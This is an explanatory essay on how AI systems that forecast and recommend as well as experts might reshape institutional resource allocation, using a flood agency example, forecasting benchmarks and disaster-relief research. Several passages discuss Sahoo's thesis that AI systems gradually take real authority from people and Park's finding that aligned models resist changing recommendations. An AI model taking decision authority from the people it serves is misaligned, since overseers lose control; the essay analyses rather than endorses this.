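# How AI systems that outperform humans could change the way institutions allocate resources

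## How institutions turn information into spending decisions

Resource allocation is how an institution decides where its money, staff and attention go. A health service divides its budget among treatments, a tax office chooses which firms to inspect, and a ministry pays for one bridge and postpones another. Most of the work is handling information. Officials collect reports, estimate what is likely to happen, compare options and write advice before somebody with the legal right to decide signs a document. AI systems have begun to do parts of this work, in some cases better than the staff. It is still unclear whether this changes only what officials know, or also who decides and on what grounds.

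### One budget, step by step

A national flood agency might have $100 million to spend next year and 400 proposals for walls, pumps, drains and the purchase of houses that will flood again.

The first stage is sensing. A flood agency gathers information from river gauges, rainfall radar, insurance claims and residents' letters, so it knows little about a valley that has no gauge and sends no letters. The next stage is selecting. The minister will not read 400 files, so analysts cover perhaps thirty in a briefing, and most of the other proposals go no further even though nobody has rejected them. Forecasting then estimates how likely the river is to flood at each remaining site, how much damage it would do, and how much of that damage a wall would prevent. To recommend schemes, staff also need a criterion for ranking them. Ranking by damage avoided per dollar favors areas with expensive property,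 while ranking by lives protected or putting poor districts first produces a different list from the same forecasts.

Authorising is the step that the law assigns to a specific person or body, in this case the minister, using money voted by a legislature. Spending follows and takes years because the agency has to buy land and hire contractors. The last step, if the agency takes it, is to learn from the results by comparing the damage from the next flood with the forecast. This learning is slow because that flood may not come for thirty years.

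Other people have divided the sequence differently. *Organizational Communications Systems and the Decision Process* presents an early model of problem solving in organisations with five stages, from recognising a problem to comparing and adapting. In a 1971 discussion, the political scientist Karl Deutsch divided attention itself into a series of steps: noticing something unfamiliar, tracking it, interpreting it, choosing a response, carrying it out and learning from the outcome (summarised in Caulfield, 2018, *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*). The number of steps is partly a matter of taste, but steps can fail separately, and a later one rarely repairs an earlier one. If a valley was left out at the briefing, for example, even a perfect forecast for the thirty schemes that remain won't help it.

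### Scarce attention and unread reports

The briefing is short because attention is scarce. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, made the classic case for this in a 1971 essay, *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, which Conversable Economist (2015) quotes at length. Just as a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce, Simon reasoned, "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", because information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. Somebody therefore has to ration attention. Readers bear most of the cost of information, since the full cost of a newspaper includes the value of the hours people spend reading it.

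Simon told a cautionary story about a foreign ministry whose teletypes fell behind whenever world events became hectic. The ministry replaced them with much faster line printers. As Caulfield quotes the story, apparently no one asked whether the foreign minister and the other people reading the messages could take in the larger volume.

Simon drew a design rule from this. A new computer or office relieves the rest of an organisation only if it absorbs more information than it puts out. The rule also applies to AI. If software writes an excellent report on each of the 400 flood proposals, it makes the minister's problem worse by adding more to read. It can solve the problem by reading all 400 and passing on five, but the institution then has to let the software choose some of what its leaders see.

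Deutsch cautioned that organisations need memory to interpret incoming information, and some redundancy so that no single bottleneck can eliminate the one item that matters. A filter without redundancy is efficient, but if it discards an important file, nobody else has a copy.

Organisations also leave information unread for reasons other than scarce attention. Martha Feldman and James March, in *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981), observed that organisations gather information they do not use, request reports they do not read, and act before they receive the supporting analysis. Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012) sets out their reasons. The people who collect information are often not the people who use it, and they have their own incentives to collect more. Decision makers expect to be judged in hindsight, so they gather information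 on every outcome they can think of. Some information is collected for surveillance and matters only when something goes wrong. Interested parties slant what they submit, and experienced readers learn to discount it. Most importantly, a large file signals that the decision maker is competent and followed a proper process, whether or not the file affected the choice.

If Feldman and March are right, a better forecast may not change a spending decision. A minister who promised a flood wall during an election campaign can commission the best flood model available, build the wall whatever the model predicts, and look more responsible for having commissioned it.

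### Better at one step

One definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work. OpenAI's charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests, instead requires the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. For government decisions, *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) uses a threshold it calls Expert AGI, which a system meets if it does at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on many different kinds of mental work.

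People disagree about whether such a system exists. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). When a reporter asked whether his closing remark was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote more directly that AGI had arrived.

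Several researchers were unconvinced by OpenAI's claim that "the AGI era" is here. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said there would surely be trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to using economic value as the yardstick, because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

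ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles under standard conditions, and 99.9% with a set-up that preserved its reasoning between requests. With the second set-up, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI, partly because the puzzles, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed scores between 97% and 100% for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

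An institution does not have to wait for this argument to end. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* explains that breadth and level of skill are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. A flood agency changes when a system does one of the agency's own steps better than its staff. For the purposes of allocation, a post-AGI information system is an AI system that gathers, selects, forecasts or recommends for an institution better than its human staff can. It may be useless for other tasks, such as persuading a farmer to sell a field.

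AI can improve some steps of a process much more than others. In November 2026, AI systems helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and make sense of the results. Bullock and colleagues describe a more modest example from public administration, based on a field evaluation of a fraud-detection system. The model correctly identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed on site that the firms did not exist. But the tax department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for tracking the flags and acting on them. Sensing had improved but the later steps had not, so much of the gain did not lead to action.

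Most current uses of AI in management are in the middle of the sequence. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, lists four of them: sorting incoming cases, proposing options that nobody had searched for, summarising long material, and letting managers explore trade-offs through "what if" questions. In the flood agency, all four would fall between sensing and authorising, and would leave the minister's formal right to decide unchanged.

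### Distraction or transformation

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that the minister's right will matter little. It predicts that post-AGI information systems will both distract governance from important problems and transform how institutions decide, gradually removing people from any meaningful part in allocating resources.

Sahoo links policy myopia, the tendency to put visible crises ahead of less visible structural risks, to a loss of human control over decisions. In the causal chain Sahoo proposes, AI systems steer resources towards whatever is salient, meaning whatever stands out regardless of its consequences. Human deliberation then looks slow and expensive by comparison, so institutions bypass it. People who no longer deliberate lose the skill and standing to do so, and eventually they cannot contest what the systems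 recommend. Elections and budget votes continue, but they no longer control how resources are allocated. Sahoo rejects the view that policy myopia is a problem of misplaced attention, which could be remedied by measures such as budgets weighted by impact.

Sahoo supports the chain with a mathematical model and simulations, but assumes the first link, that the systems select and amplify information to hold attention. That describes a social media feed better than a flood model. An agency that buys software to reduce expected damage hasn't asked for a system that holds attention, although its minister may answer to voters who get their news from social media feeds. One link can also occur without the others. An institution might respond to headlines for decades without delegating a decision, or delegate nearly every decision to a system that doesn't use them as input.

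Testing the claim against evidence requires more precise definitions of distraction and transformation. A reform or new system counts as *transformation* if it changes who decides, the criterion they use, or the options they choose among. It counts as *distraction* if it changes only what decision makers look at, however much money moves as a result.

| Change at the flood agency | What changed | Verdict |
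|---|---|---|
| The briefing leads with last week's flooded town | What the minister looks at | Distraction |
| Money goes out automatically when a forecast passes a set level | Authority | Transformation |
| Software ranks schemes by property value, where staff used to rank by lives protected | Criterion | Transformation |
| Software discards every proposal to move houses before staff see the list | Options | Transformation |

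The labels classify changes by kind, regardless of whether they are good or bad. A briefing that draws the minister's attention to a neglected valley counts as distraction in this sense, but it may save lives. Automatic payment is a transformation that many flood victims would welcome.

Sahoo describes an institution that knows prevention would do far more good but still funds the visible crisis, because doing so is rewarded with attention. If the minister responsible never saw the evidence on prevention, only attention has shifted, and showing the minister that evidence should change the spending. If the minister reads the evidence, agrees with it and still funds the project that was on television, the working criterion is publicity, whatever criteria the official guidance contains. Publicity may already have been the criterion before the AI system was introduced, so testing whether the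 system changed it also requires a comparison with earlier years.

Formal authority is the legal right to decide, and real authority is effective control over what is decided. Park, who takes the distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, notes that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers still sign off. Their sign-off is therefore weak evidence that they control the decision. Better evidence is how often they depart from the system's recommendation and whether they have any independent grounds for doing so.

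### What kinds of evidence exist

In a field experiment, researchers give a tool or reform to some offices and not others, ideally at random, and compare what the offices then do. This method gives the clearest evidence that the tool or reform caused a change. But each result covers one system in one setting, usually over months or a few years, so experiments are poor at detecting a slow loss of expertise. Historical cases cover whole institutions over long periods, but many things changed at once, and the technologies involved, such as faster printers or the telegraph, could not recommend anything.

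Vendors train commercial AI systems towards certain values before selling them, a process they call alignment. Park's formal model works out, from stated assumptions, how hard it is for a buyer to get a different recommendation from such a system. Suppose the system favours option B over option A with probability *p* when the question is worded neutrally. To tip it towards A, the buyer's instructions must push that probability below one half. Park measures the size of the push by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of how far one probability distribution is from another, and the minimum is ½ ln(½ ÷ *p*) + ½ ln(½ ÷ (1 − *p*)). This is about 0.51 for *p* = 0.90, 1.61 for 0.99 and 2.76 for 0.999. If the vendor's training caps the total push, the buyer cannot reverse a default that needs a larger one.

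Park ran experiments because the algebra alone cannot show that any real cap is that tight. The experiments used 20 business scenarios, each with two options, to compare versions of Meta's Llama model before and after alignment training. After the training, the model was substantially less able to change its recommendation, even when the context gave it a legitimate reason to. None of the answers affected a real budget, but the algebra and the experiments together are stronger evidence than either would be alone.

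Scenarios such as Sahoo's, which is set around 2049, are the weakest evidence about what will happen. They are useful for showing that a possible sequence of events is coherent and for identifying which steps need checking.

These kinds of evidence go out of date at different rates. A measurement of an AI system's accuracy can be obsolete within months. Findings about how voters reward visible spending, or why officials leave reports unread, should last longer because they depend on human habits. Some findings fall in between, such as how much officials trust a machine's advice, since that may depend on how good the advice has become.

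## How well AI systems forecast, and what a better forecast is worth

Forecasting is the part of the flood agency's work where AI systems are easiest to compare with people. Both can answer the same question before anyone knows the outcome, and researchers can then check whose answer was closer. Researchers have run such comparisons regularly since 2024. During 2026 the best AI systems became about as accurate as the best human forecasters.

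### Scoring a forecast

A single dry year cannot show whether a 30% chance of flooding was a good forecast, so researchers score many forecasts together, usually with the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a forecaster gives one valley an 80% chance of flooding and another 30%, and only the first floods, the squared differences are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, which average 0.065. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

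Because the error is squared, forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If the true chance is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. For a valley with a true 30% risk, a forecast of 30% has an expected score of 0.21, while a forecast of 10% has one of 0.25.

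Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Anyone can score close to zero by giving a very low probability to floods in a desert, so forecasters can be compared fairly only if they answer the same questions or their scores are corrected for difficulty.

### Inside a forecasting system

Most specialised forecasting systems are ordinary language models inside a program that manages the research. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe one they built at the investment firm Bridgewater and measure what its stages contribute on 498 questions.

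The system runs ten copies of a model on the same question. Each copy chooses its own searches, reads the results and decides what to look up next. This search method cut the Brier score from 0.1230 to 0.1140. The copies often disagree because one misses a key article or another starts from the wrong historical frequency, so averaging their forecasts helps. A single copy scored 0.1182 on the same questions.

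A supervisor model then looks for the points on which the ten disagree and runs more searches to settle them, which brought the score to 0.1125. A supervisor that read the ten answers and picked its own number without searching further did worse than the plain average, apparently because it gave too much weight to outliers.

The last stage is calibration, which corrects language models' tendency to give probabilities too close to 50%. The system converts each probability to log odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), multiplies by √3 and converts back. A forecast of 60% becomes 67%, and 80% becomes 92%. The complete system scored 0.1076, compared with 0.1110 on the same questions for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments.

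The questions in that comparison came from 2024, so a search could turn up an article written after the event that revealed the answer. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of search results leaked information this way, and found that the score barely changed even under pessimistic assumptions about the leaks. They also tested the system on 64 live questions, where no leak is possible. It scored 0.1002 with search. Without search it scored 0.3609, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

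Other systems follow a similar plan. Cassi AI's system first breaks the question into sub-questions, which for a flood might include how full the reservoir is and how much snow lies upstream. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* estimated from a tournament in autumn 2025 that this kind of program improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

These systems are also cheap. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in July 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander asked one whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7% after five minutes, at a cost of $8. A second system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Hiring a team of superforecasters for one question costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. At $8 each, forecasts for all 400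 of the flood agency's proposals would cost $3,200.

### ForecastBench and its human baseline

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, a continuous comparison of AI and human forecasts. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and conflict counts. The other half come from forecasting platforms, including prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) reported that when the benchmark began, models such as GPT-4 Turbo were only about as accurate as the median forecast from members of the public.

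In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed 41% of the time, a p-value of 0.41. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a difference real. Failing to find a difference does not show that none exists, and the institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

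ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reported in October that the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 and the best specialised AI systems 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored just over 61. A forecaster who gave every event in a set a 68.9% chance would score 68.9 if all of them happened. The best human and AI forecasters are therefore much better than chance but still far from perfect.

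Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts and so has an interest in the matter, objected within days of the July announcement. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters answered in July 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to revise, while the AI systems have answered new questions since. Teams that discuss and update do better than individuals. The institute concedes the main point, that its comparison rests on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

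A second objection is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price on market questions, which they can copy. Good Judgment noted that the answers of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that submitting the displayed price unchanged would score about 70.9 on market questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. After a correction for multiple testing, none did demonstrably better, not even the superforecasters, who also saw the price.

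The simplest systems got most of their accuracy from the market price. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without it, barely better than guessing, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored higher still if they had submitted the price as their forecast.

This matters for allocation because no betting market covers questions such as whether a particular drain will overflow. The evidence on systems that do their own research is more encouraging. On 76 market questions, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.085 without seeing any price, while the market price scored 0.096 (lower is better). But on 1,610 harder questions from heavily traded markets, the system did worse than the price, scoring 0.1258 against 0.1106. A weighted mixture of the two scored about 0.106, so the system had found information that the traders had missed. A flood agency with no market to consult would have to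 rely on the system's own research, and a test of 76 questions is weak evidence for doing so.

### Live matches at Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids relying on an old human baseline by having people and AI systems answer the same new questions in the same season. It hides the answers of its ten professional forecasters, the Pros, from the AI systems, or bots. It then combines the ten best bots into a team and scores that team against the Pros. A negative score means the Pros were more accurate.

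| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The spring match covered 99 questions, and Metaculus gave a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots may have been slightly better or somewhat worse than the Pros. The Pros were ahead on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer match, which means there was almost no evidence of a difference between the two groups.

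Choosing the right bots made a large difference. In the summer, a team of all 274 scored −12.08. An institution that buys a forecasting system without checking its record could easily end up with one of the 264 that were not selected. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot that summer, down from nine in the spring.

Metaculus also holds a seasonal Cup of about fifty questions, open to people and bots. In spring 2026 humans finished first and second, and a system from the start-up Preseen came third. Forecasters on the site then gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. By 20 August bots held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In September AI systems took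 the top two places (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026), the first time an AI had won.

Luck plays a large part in a contest of fifty questions, so the Cup is weaker evidence than the matches between teams. But these results and those from ForecastBench all fit the conclusion that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within months and have clear answers.

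AI systems may not get much better at forecasting. Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a translation of an article in The Economist, says the key question is whether some limits on prediction apply to both people and AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already argued that trained people are close to such a limit on geopolitical events, because most of their remaining error is due to chance. Alexander disagrees. Parity between AI and human forecasters in 2026 is consistent with both views, but he expects another year or two of results to settle the question.

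Good results on ordinary questions also don't guarantee good results on strange ones. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that top human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, within the year. One of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was solved in November.

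### Picking projects

Few of these questions resemble a spending decision. An experiment in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) comes closer. People and language models ranked 30 technology projects by how much money they expected each to raise on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. They all read the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words and made their predictions in autumn 2025, while the campaigns were still open.

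Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, and the projects were ranked by their number of wins. The ranking from the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the final result, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The best of three MBA-trained investors reached 0.45, and a combined ranking from 346 managers reached 0.19. Gemini put 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with 67% for the best investor. With 30 projects, the gap between Gemini and that investor falls just short of the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063). The evidence for a gap between Gemini and the managers is much stronger.

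Combining the best model's ranking with the best human investor's gave a score of 0.67, lower than the model's alone.

A more accurate overall ranking did not guarantee better top picks, however. The projects raised between $10 and $481,926, and a few of them raised nearly all the money. The managers' top five choices raised 85% as much as the five most successful projects. The best investor's top five raised only 50% as much, despite a much better ranking overall, because the investor's mistakes were among the top projects while the managers' were among mediocre ones. An agency that can fund only five projects should care far more about mistakes at the top of the ranking than about mistakes in the middle.

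Kickstarter is in some ways an easy setting for forecasting, because the results arrive within weeks and thousands of strangers determine them. A flood wall's success also depends on whether the agency can buy the land and supervise the builder, which a 500-word summary won't reveal.

### What would happen if we acted

To decide where to build a flood wall, the agency needs to know how much damage the wall would prevent in each place. Even a perfect forecast of floods would not be enough to work that out, and most forecasting contests don't include questions of this kind.

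A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of one event if another occurs. A *causal forecast* estimates how an outcome would change if somebody took an action. The two are easy to confuse. Alexander gives the example of someone asking in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The right answer may be yes even if the Democrats do no harm, because voters may turn to them when the economy is already weak, and a weak economy tends to stay weak.

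A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the economy before the election is equally likely to be weak or strong. The Democrats win 80% of the time if it is weak and 40% if it is strong. After the election, the economy has a 70% chance of being bad if it started weak and a 20% chance if it started strong, whoever wins. The chance of a bad economy is then 53% after a Democratic win and about 33% after a Republican one. Both conditional forecasts are correct, even though the election result has no effect on the economy.

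A flood agency could face the same problem. If it builds walls where rivers are dangerous, valleys with new walls may flood more often than valleys without them, and a careless reader of the conditional forecasts would conclude that walls cause floods.

One way to avoid this error is to hold the other causes fixed. In the invented election, a forecaster who looks only at economies that started weak finds 70% under either party, and the false effect disappears. Alexander suggests that AI systems could do this on a large scale. Ten yes-or-no background conditions produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. No human team would forecast them all, but for software the obstacle is mostly the cost of computing. Omitting a condition that matters still leaves the error in place. At least one company already tries something similar, but no study shows how well it works.

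The evidence on how well AI systems answer conditional questions is poor. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand them. Researchers Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement, and in November 2026 they still thought the systems were worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters. A new benchmark was in preparation.

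Causal forecasts are harder to check, because nobody can observe the same valley both with and without a wall. The institute's planned test avoids this problem by using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision, play on many times and compare the results with an AI system's predictions. Although the game is much simpler than a river basin, the test could show whether a system that forecasts well can also distinguish events that cause a disaster from those that only accompany it. Until such results exist, the parity figures support using AI to estimate where floods will happen, but give much less support for using it to judge which scheme would prevent the most damage.

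### When a better forecast changes a decision

Suppose the agency does know what preparation achieves. Preparing a region costs 1 unit and prevents all the damage from a flood, while a flood in an unprepared region costs 10. Each region has a 5% chance of flooding this year. The expected cost per region is therefore 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 if the agency does nothing and 1 if it prepares, so without better information it should prepare nowhere.

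For a single region with flood risk *p*, preparation is worthwhile when 10*p* is greater than 1, or when the risk is above 10%. A forecast has value only if it moves some region's estimated risk across that threshold.

Now suppose a forecasting system can separate high-risk regions from low-risk ones. It gives a fifth of them a 20% risk and the rest 1.25%, which still averages 5%. The agency prepares the high-risk fifth, at a cost of 0.2 per region overall. Losses in the unprepared regions add an expected 0.8 × 0.0125 × 10 = 0.1 per region overall. The total is 0.3, so the forecast saves 0.2 per region. If one unit is a million dollars, the saving is $200,000 per region, far more than the $8 price of a forecast.

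Another system forecasts 8% for half the regions and 2% for the other half. Its Brier score is better than that of a flat 5% forecast, but no region reaches 10%, so the agency does what it would have done anyway.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | What the agency does | Expected loss per region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% everywhere | 0.0475 | Prepares nowhere | 0.5 |
| Half at 8%, half at 2% | 0.0466 | Prepares nowhere | 0.5 |
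| A fifth at 20%, the rest at 1.25% | 0.0419 | Prepares the fifth | 0.3 |
| Perfect foresight | 0 | Prepares the 5% that will flood | 0.05 |

The value of a forecast therefore depends on both the forecast and the decision it informs. If preparation cost only 0.5, the threshold for preparing would fall to 5%. The agency would then prepare the regions at 8%, and the previously worthless forecast would save 0.15 per region. The forecast can also help when the budget is fixed. If the legislature has already voted enough money to prepare a tenth of the regions, and the agency will spend it regardless, choosing them from the 8% group prevents more damage than choosing them at random.

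A limited budget can also reduce the value of a good forecast. If the agency has money to prepare only a tenth of the regions, it can prepare just half of those at 20%. The expected loss is then 0.4, and the forecast is worth half as much even though it is just as accurate.

People have to set the costs in this calculation, however good the forecast is. If the minister decides that the deaths and disruption from a flood should count as much as the property damage, the cost of an unprepared flood doubles to 20 and the threshold for preparing falls from 10% to 5%. Some institutions write the threshold into a trigger rule, which releases money when a forecast passes it, but in most institutions somebody still has to read the forecast and act.

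These sums also leave out the benefits of making a forecast, which Harford argues are much of its value. In a good scenario exercise, experts and decision makers think through together what might happen, and they come to understand the problem better. Similarly, someone who has an AI system write an essay misses the thinking that goes into drafting it, however good the essay is. Harford cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation, presumably because good forecasting requires an open mind.

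The argument is strongest where people used to do the forecasting themselves. The flood agency's staff were never going to spend a week on each of 400 proposals, so for most of them a machine's forecast replaces no human thought. It might replace some for the thirty schemes in the briefing. Analysts who have argued over the likely height of a river know which assumptions are shaky, and they will need that knowledge when conditions change or the system gives a strange answer. The agency could keep some of that knowledge by having analysts write down their own probabilities before they see the machine's, which would also let it compare the accuracy of the two sets of forecasts.

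## How visible events draw money away from larger risks

A flood agency with excellent forecasts can still spend its money in the wrong valley if the minister responds to whichever flood was on television. Sahoo calls this salience capture and treats it as the first step from policy myopia to a loss of human control. AI systems that compete for attention rank sudden, upsetting events above slow risks. Officials and voters see those events first, so officials face pressure to act quickly and visibly. Prevention is mostly invisible and brings them little credit, so they postpone it. A prevention programme that keeps losing funding has no results to show and few political allies, which weakens its case in the next budget.

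Sahoo's equations include a quantity for how strongly AI amplifies salient events. In the equations, more amplification leads institutions to delegate more decisions, but they don't explain why a government's AI system would amplify such events. Researchers have measured some of the other steps, though in governments that used no such AI.

| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| AI systems used by governments push dramatic events to the top | Conjecture |
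| News coverage changes which disasters receive money | Measured for US relief abroad |
| Voters reward relief and ignore prevention | Measured for US presidential elections, with a complication |
| Highlighting a problem makes officials act on it | Measured in one small experiment |
| Prevention loses money as a result | Budget totals fit, but other causes could explain them |

### Disaster relief and the evening news

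In May 1999, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day, a student shot six classmates at a high school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine massacre. American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm. The US ambassador did not declare a disaster, so the victims received no American government relief. About a year earlier, a storm of almost the same size had struck India when there was less other news. The networks covered that storm, the ambassador declared a disaster two days later, and relief followed.

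*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) compares 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. Finding that disasters in the news received more aid would not show that coverage increased aid, because severe disasters attract more of both. The study therefore needed what economists call an instrument, in this case something that affected coverage but had nothing to do with the victims' needs.

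The study used the Olympic Games and news pressure to measure how much other news competed with a disaster for coverage. News pressure is the number of minutes that the evening news gave to its top three items, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. When a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder in October 1995, for example, the top three items took up sixteen and a half minutes of a half-hour broadcast, which left little room for an earthquake abroad.

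When the top three news items ran 2.4 minutes longer, a disaster's chance of coverage fell by 4 percentage points and its chance of relief by 3. A disaster during the Olympics was 5 points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. These are large differences, since only about a fifth of all disasters received relief.

By the same estimates, a disaster in the busiest news period needed about 5.6 times as many deaths as one in the quietest to have the same chance of relief. Each extra minute of news pressure lowers the probability of relief by 0.0078, and each unit of the natural logarithm of the number killed raises it by 0.0442. The busiest and quietest periods differed by 9.77 minutes, so the ratio is *e*^(0.0078 × 9.77 ÷ 0.0442). During the Olympics, the ratio was about three.

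News coverage had no effect on relief for many disasters, because they were either so severe that aid was certain or so small that it was out of the question. Averaged over all disasters, coverage raised the chance of relief by at most about 16 percentage points. For disasters that reach the news only when little else is happening, the estimated increase is about 70 percentage points, with a large standard error of 25.

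News coverage regularly neglects some kinds of disaster victims. For every person who dies in a volcanic disaster, 38,920 must die in a food shortage to give the same chance of network coverage. More recently, Fetzer and Garg (2025) examined 135 million articles published since 2016 and found a similar bias, with foreign coverage favouring earthquakes, accidents and wildfires over floods, droughts and extreme temperatures.

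Big stories might distract officials directly, whatever the networks show. An official might overlook a flood because of a war, for example, but a slow news day is unlikely in itself to make an official more generous. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore dropped the third of each year's disasters that occurred when news pressure was highest. The estimated effect of coverage on relief hardly changed, although the smaller sample made it less precise.

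An ambassador living in the affected country hardly needs American television to learn about a storm there, so coverage probably changed what officials stood to gain by acting more than what they knew. Eisensee and Strömberg could not identify the mechanism, but they suggest that viewers may lobby for aid, politicians may want credit for responding, or officials may read coverage as a sign that the public cares. If the wish for credit is the main reason, publicity was in practice already one of the criteria for American relief decades before language models existed. However, their data cover only relief, so they show money moving between groups of victims, not from prevention to relief.

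### What voters reward

The evidence on prevention comes from elections. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined presidential results from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending in more than 3,000 American counties. They compared each county with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between counties, such as how exposed they usually are to hurricanes. They also accounted for national swings in each election.

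The president's party gained votes where the government spent more on disaster relief. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per resident added about 0.77 percentage points to the party's vote share, and each extra vote cost roughly $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency training, had no detectable effect on votes.

Spending on disaster preparedness saved much more than it cost. A 1% increase over two election cycles cost $6.7 million and reduced damage in the following cycle by about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Counting later years, each dollar saved about $15. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and only $195 million on preparedness. The savings per dollar are averages, and agencies tend to fund the most urgent projects first, so an additional dollar would probably save less.

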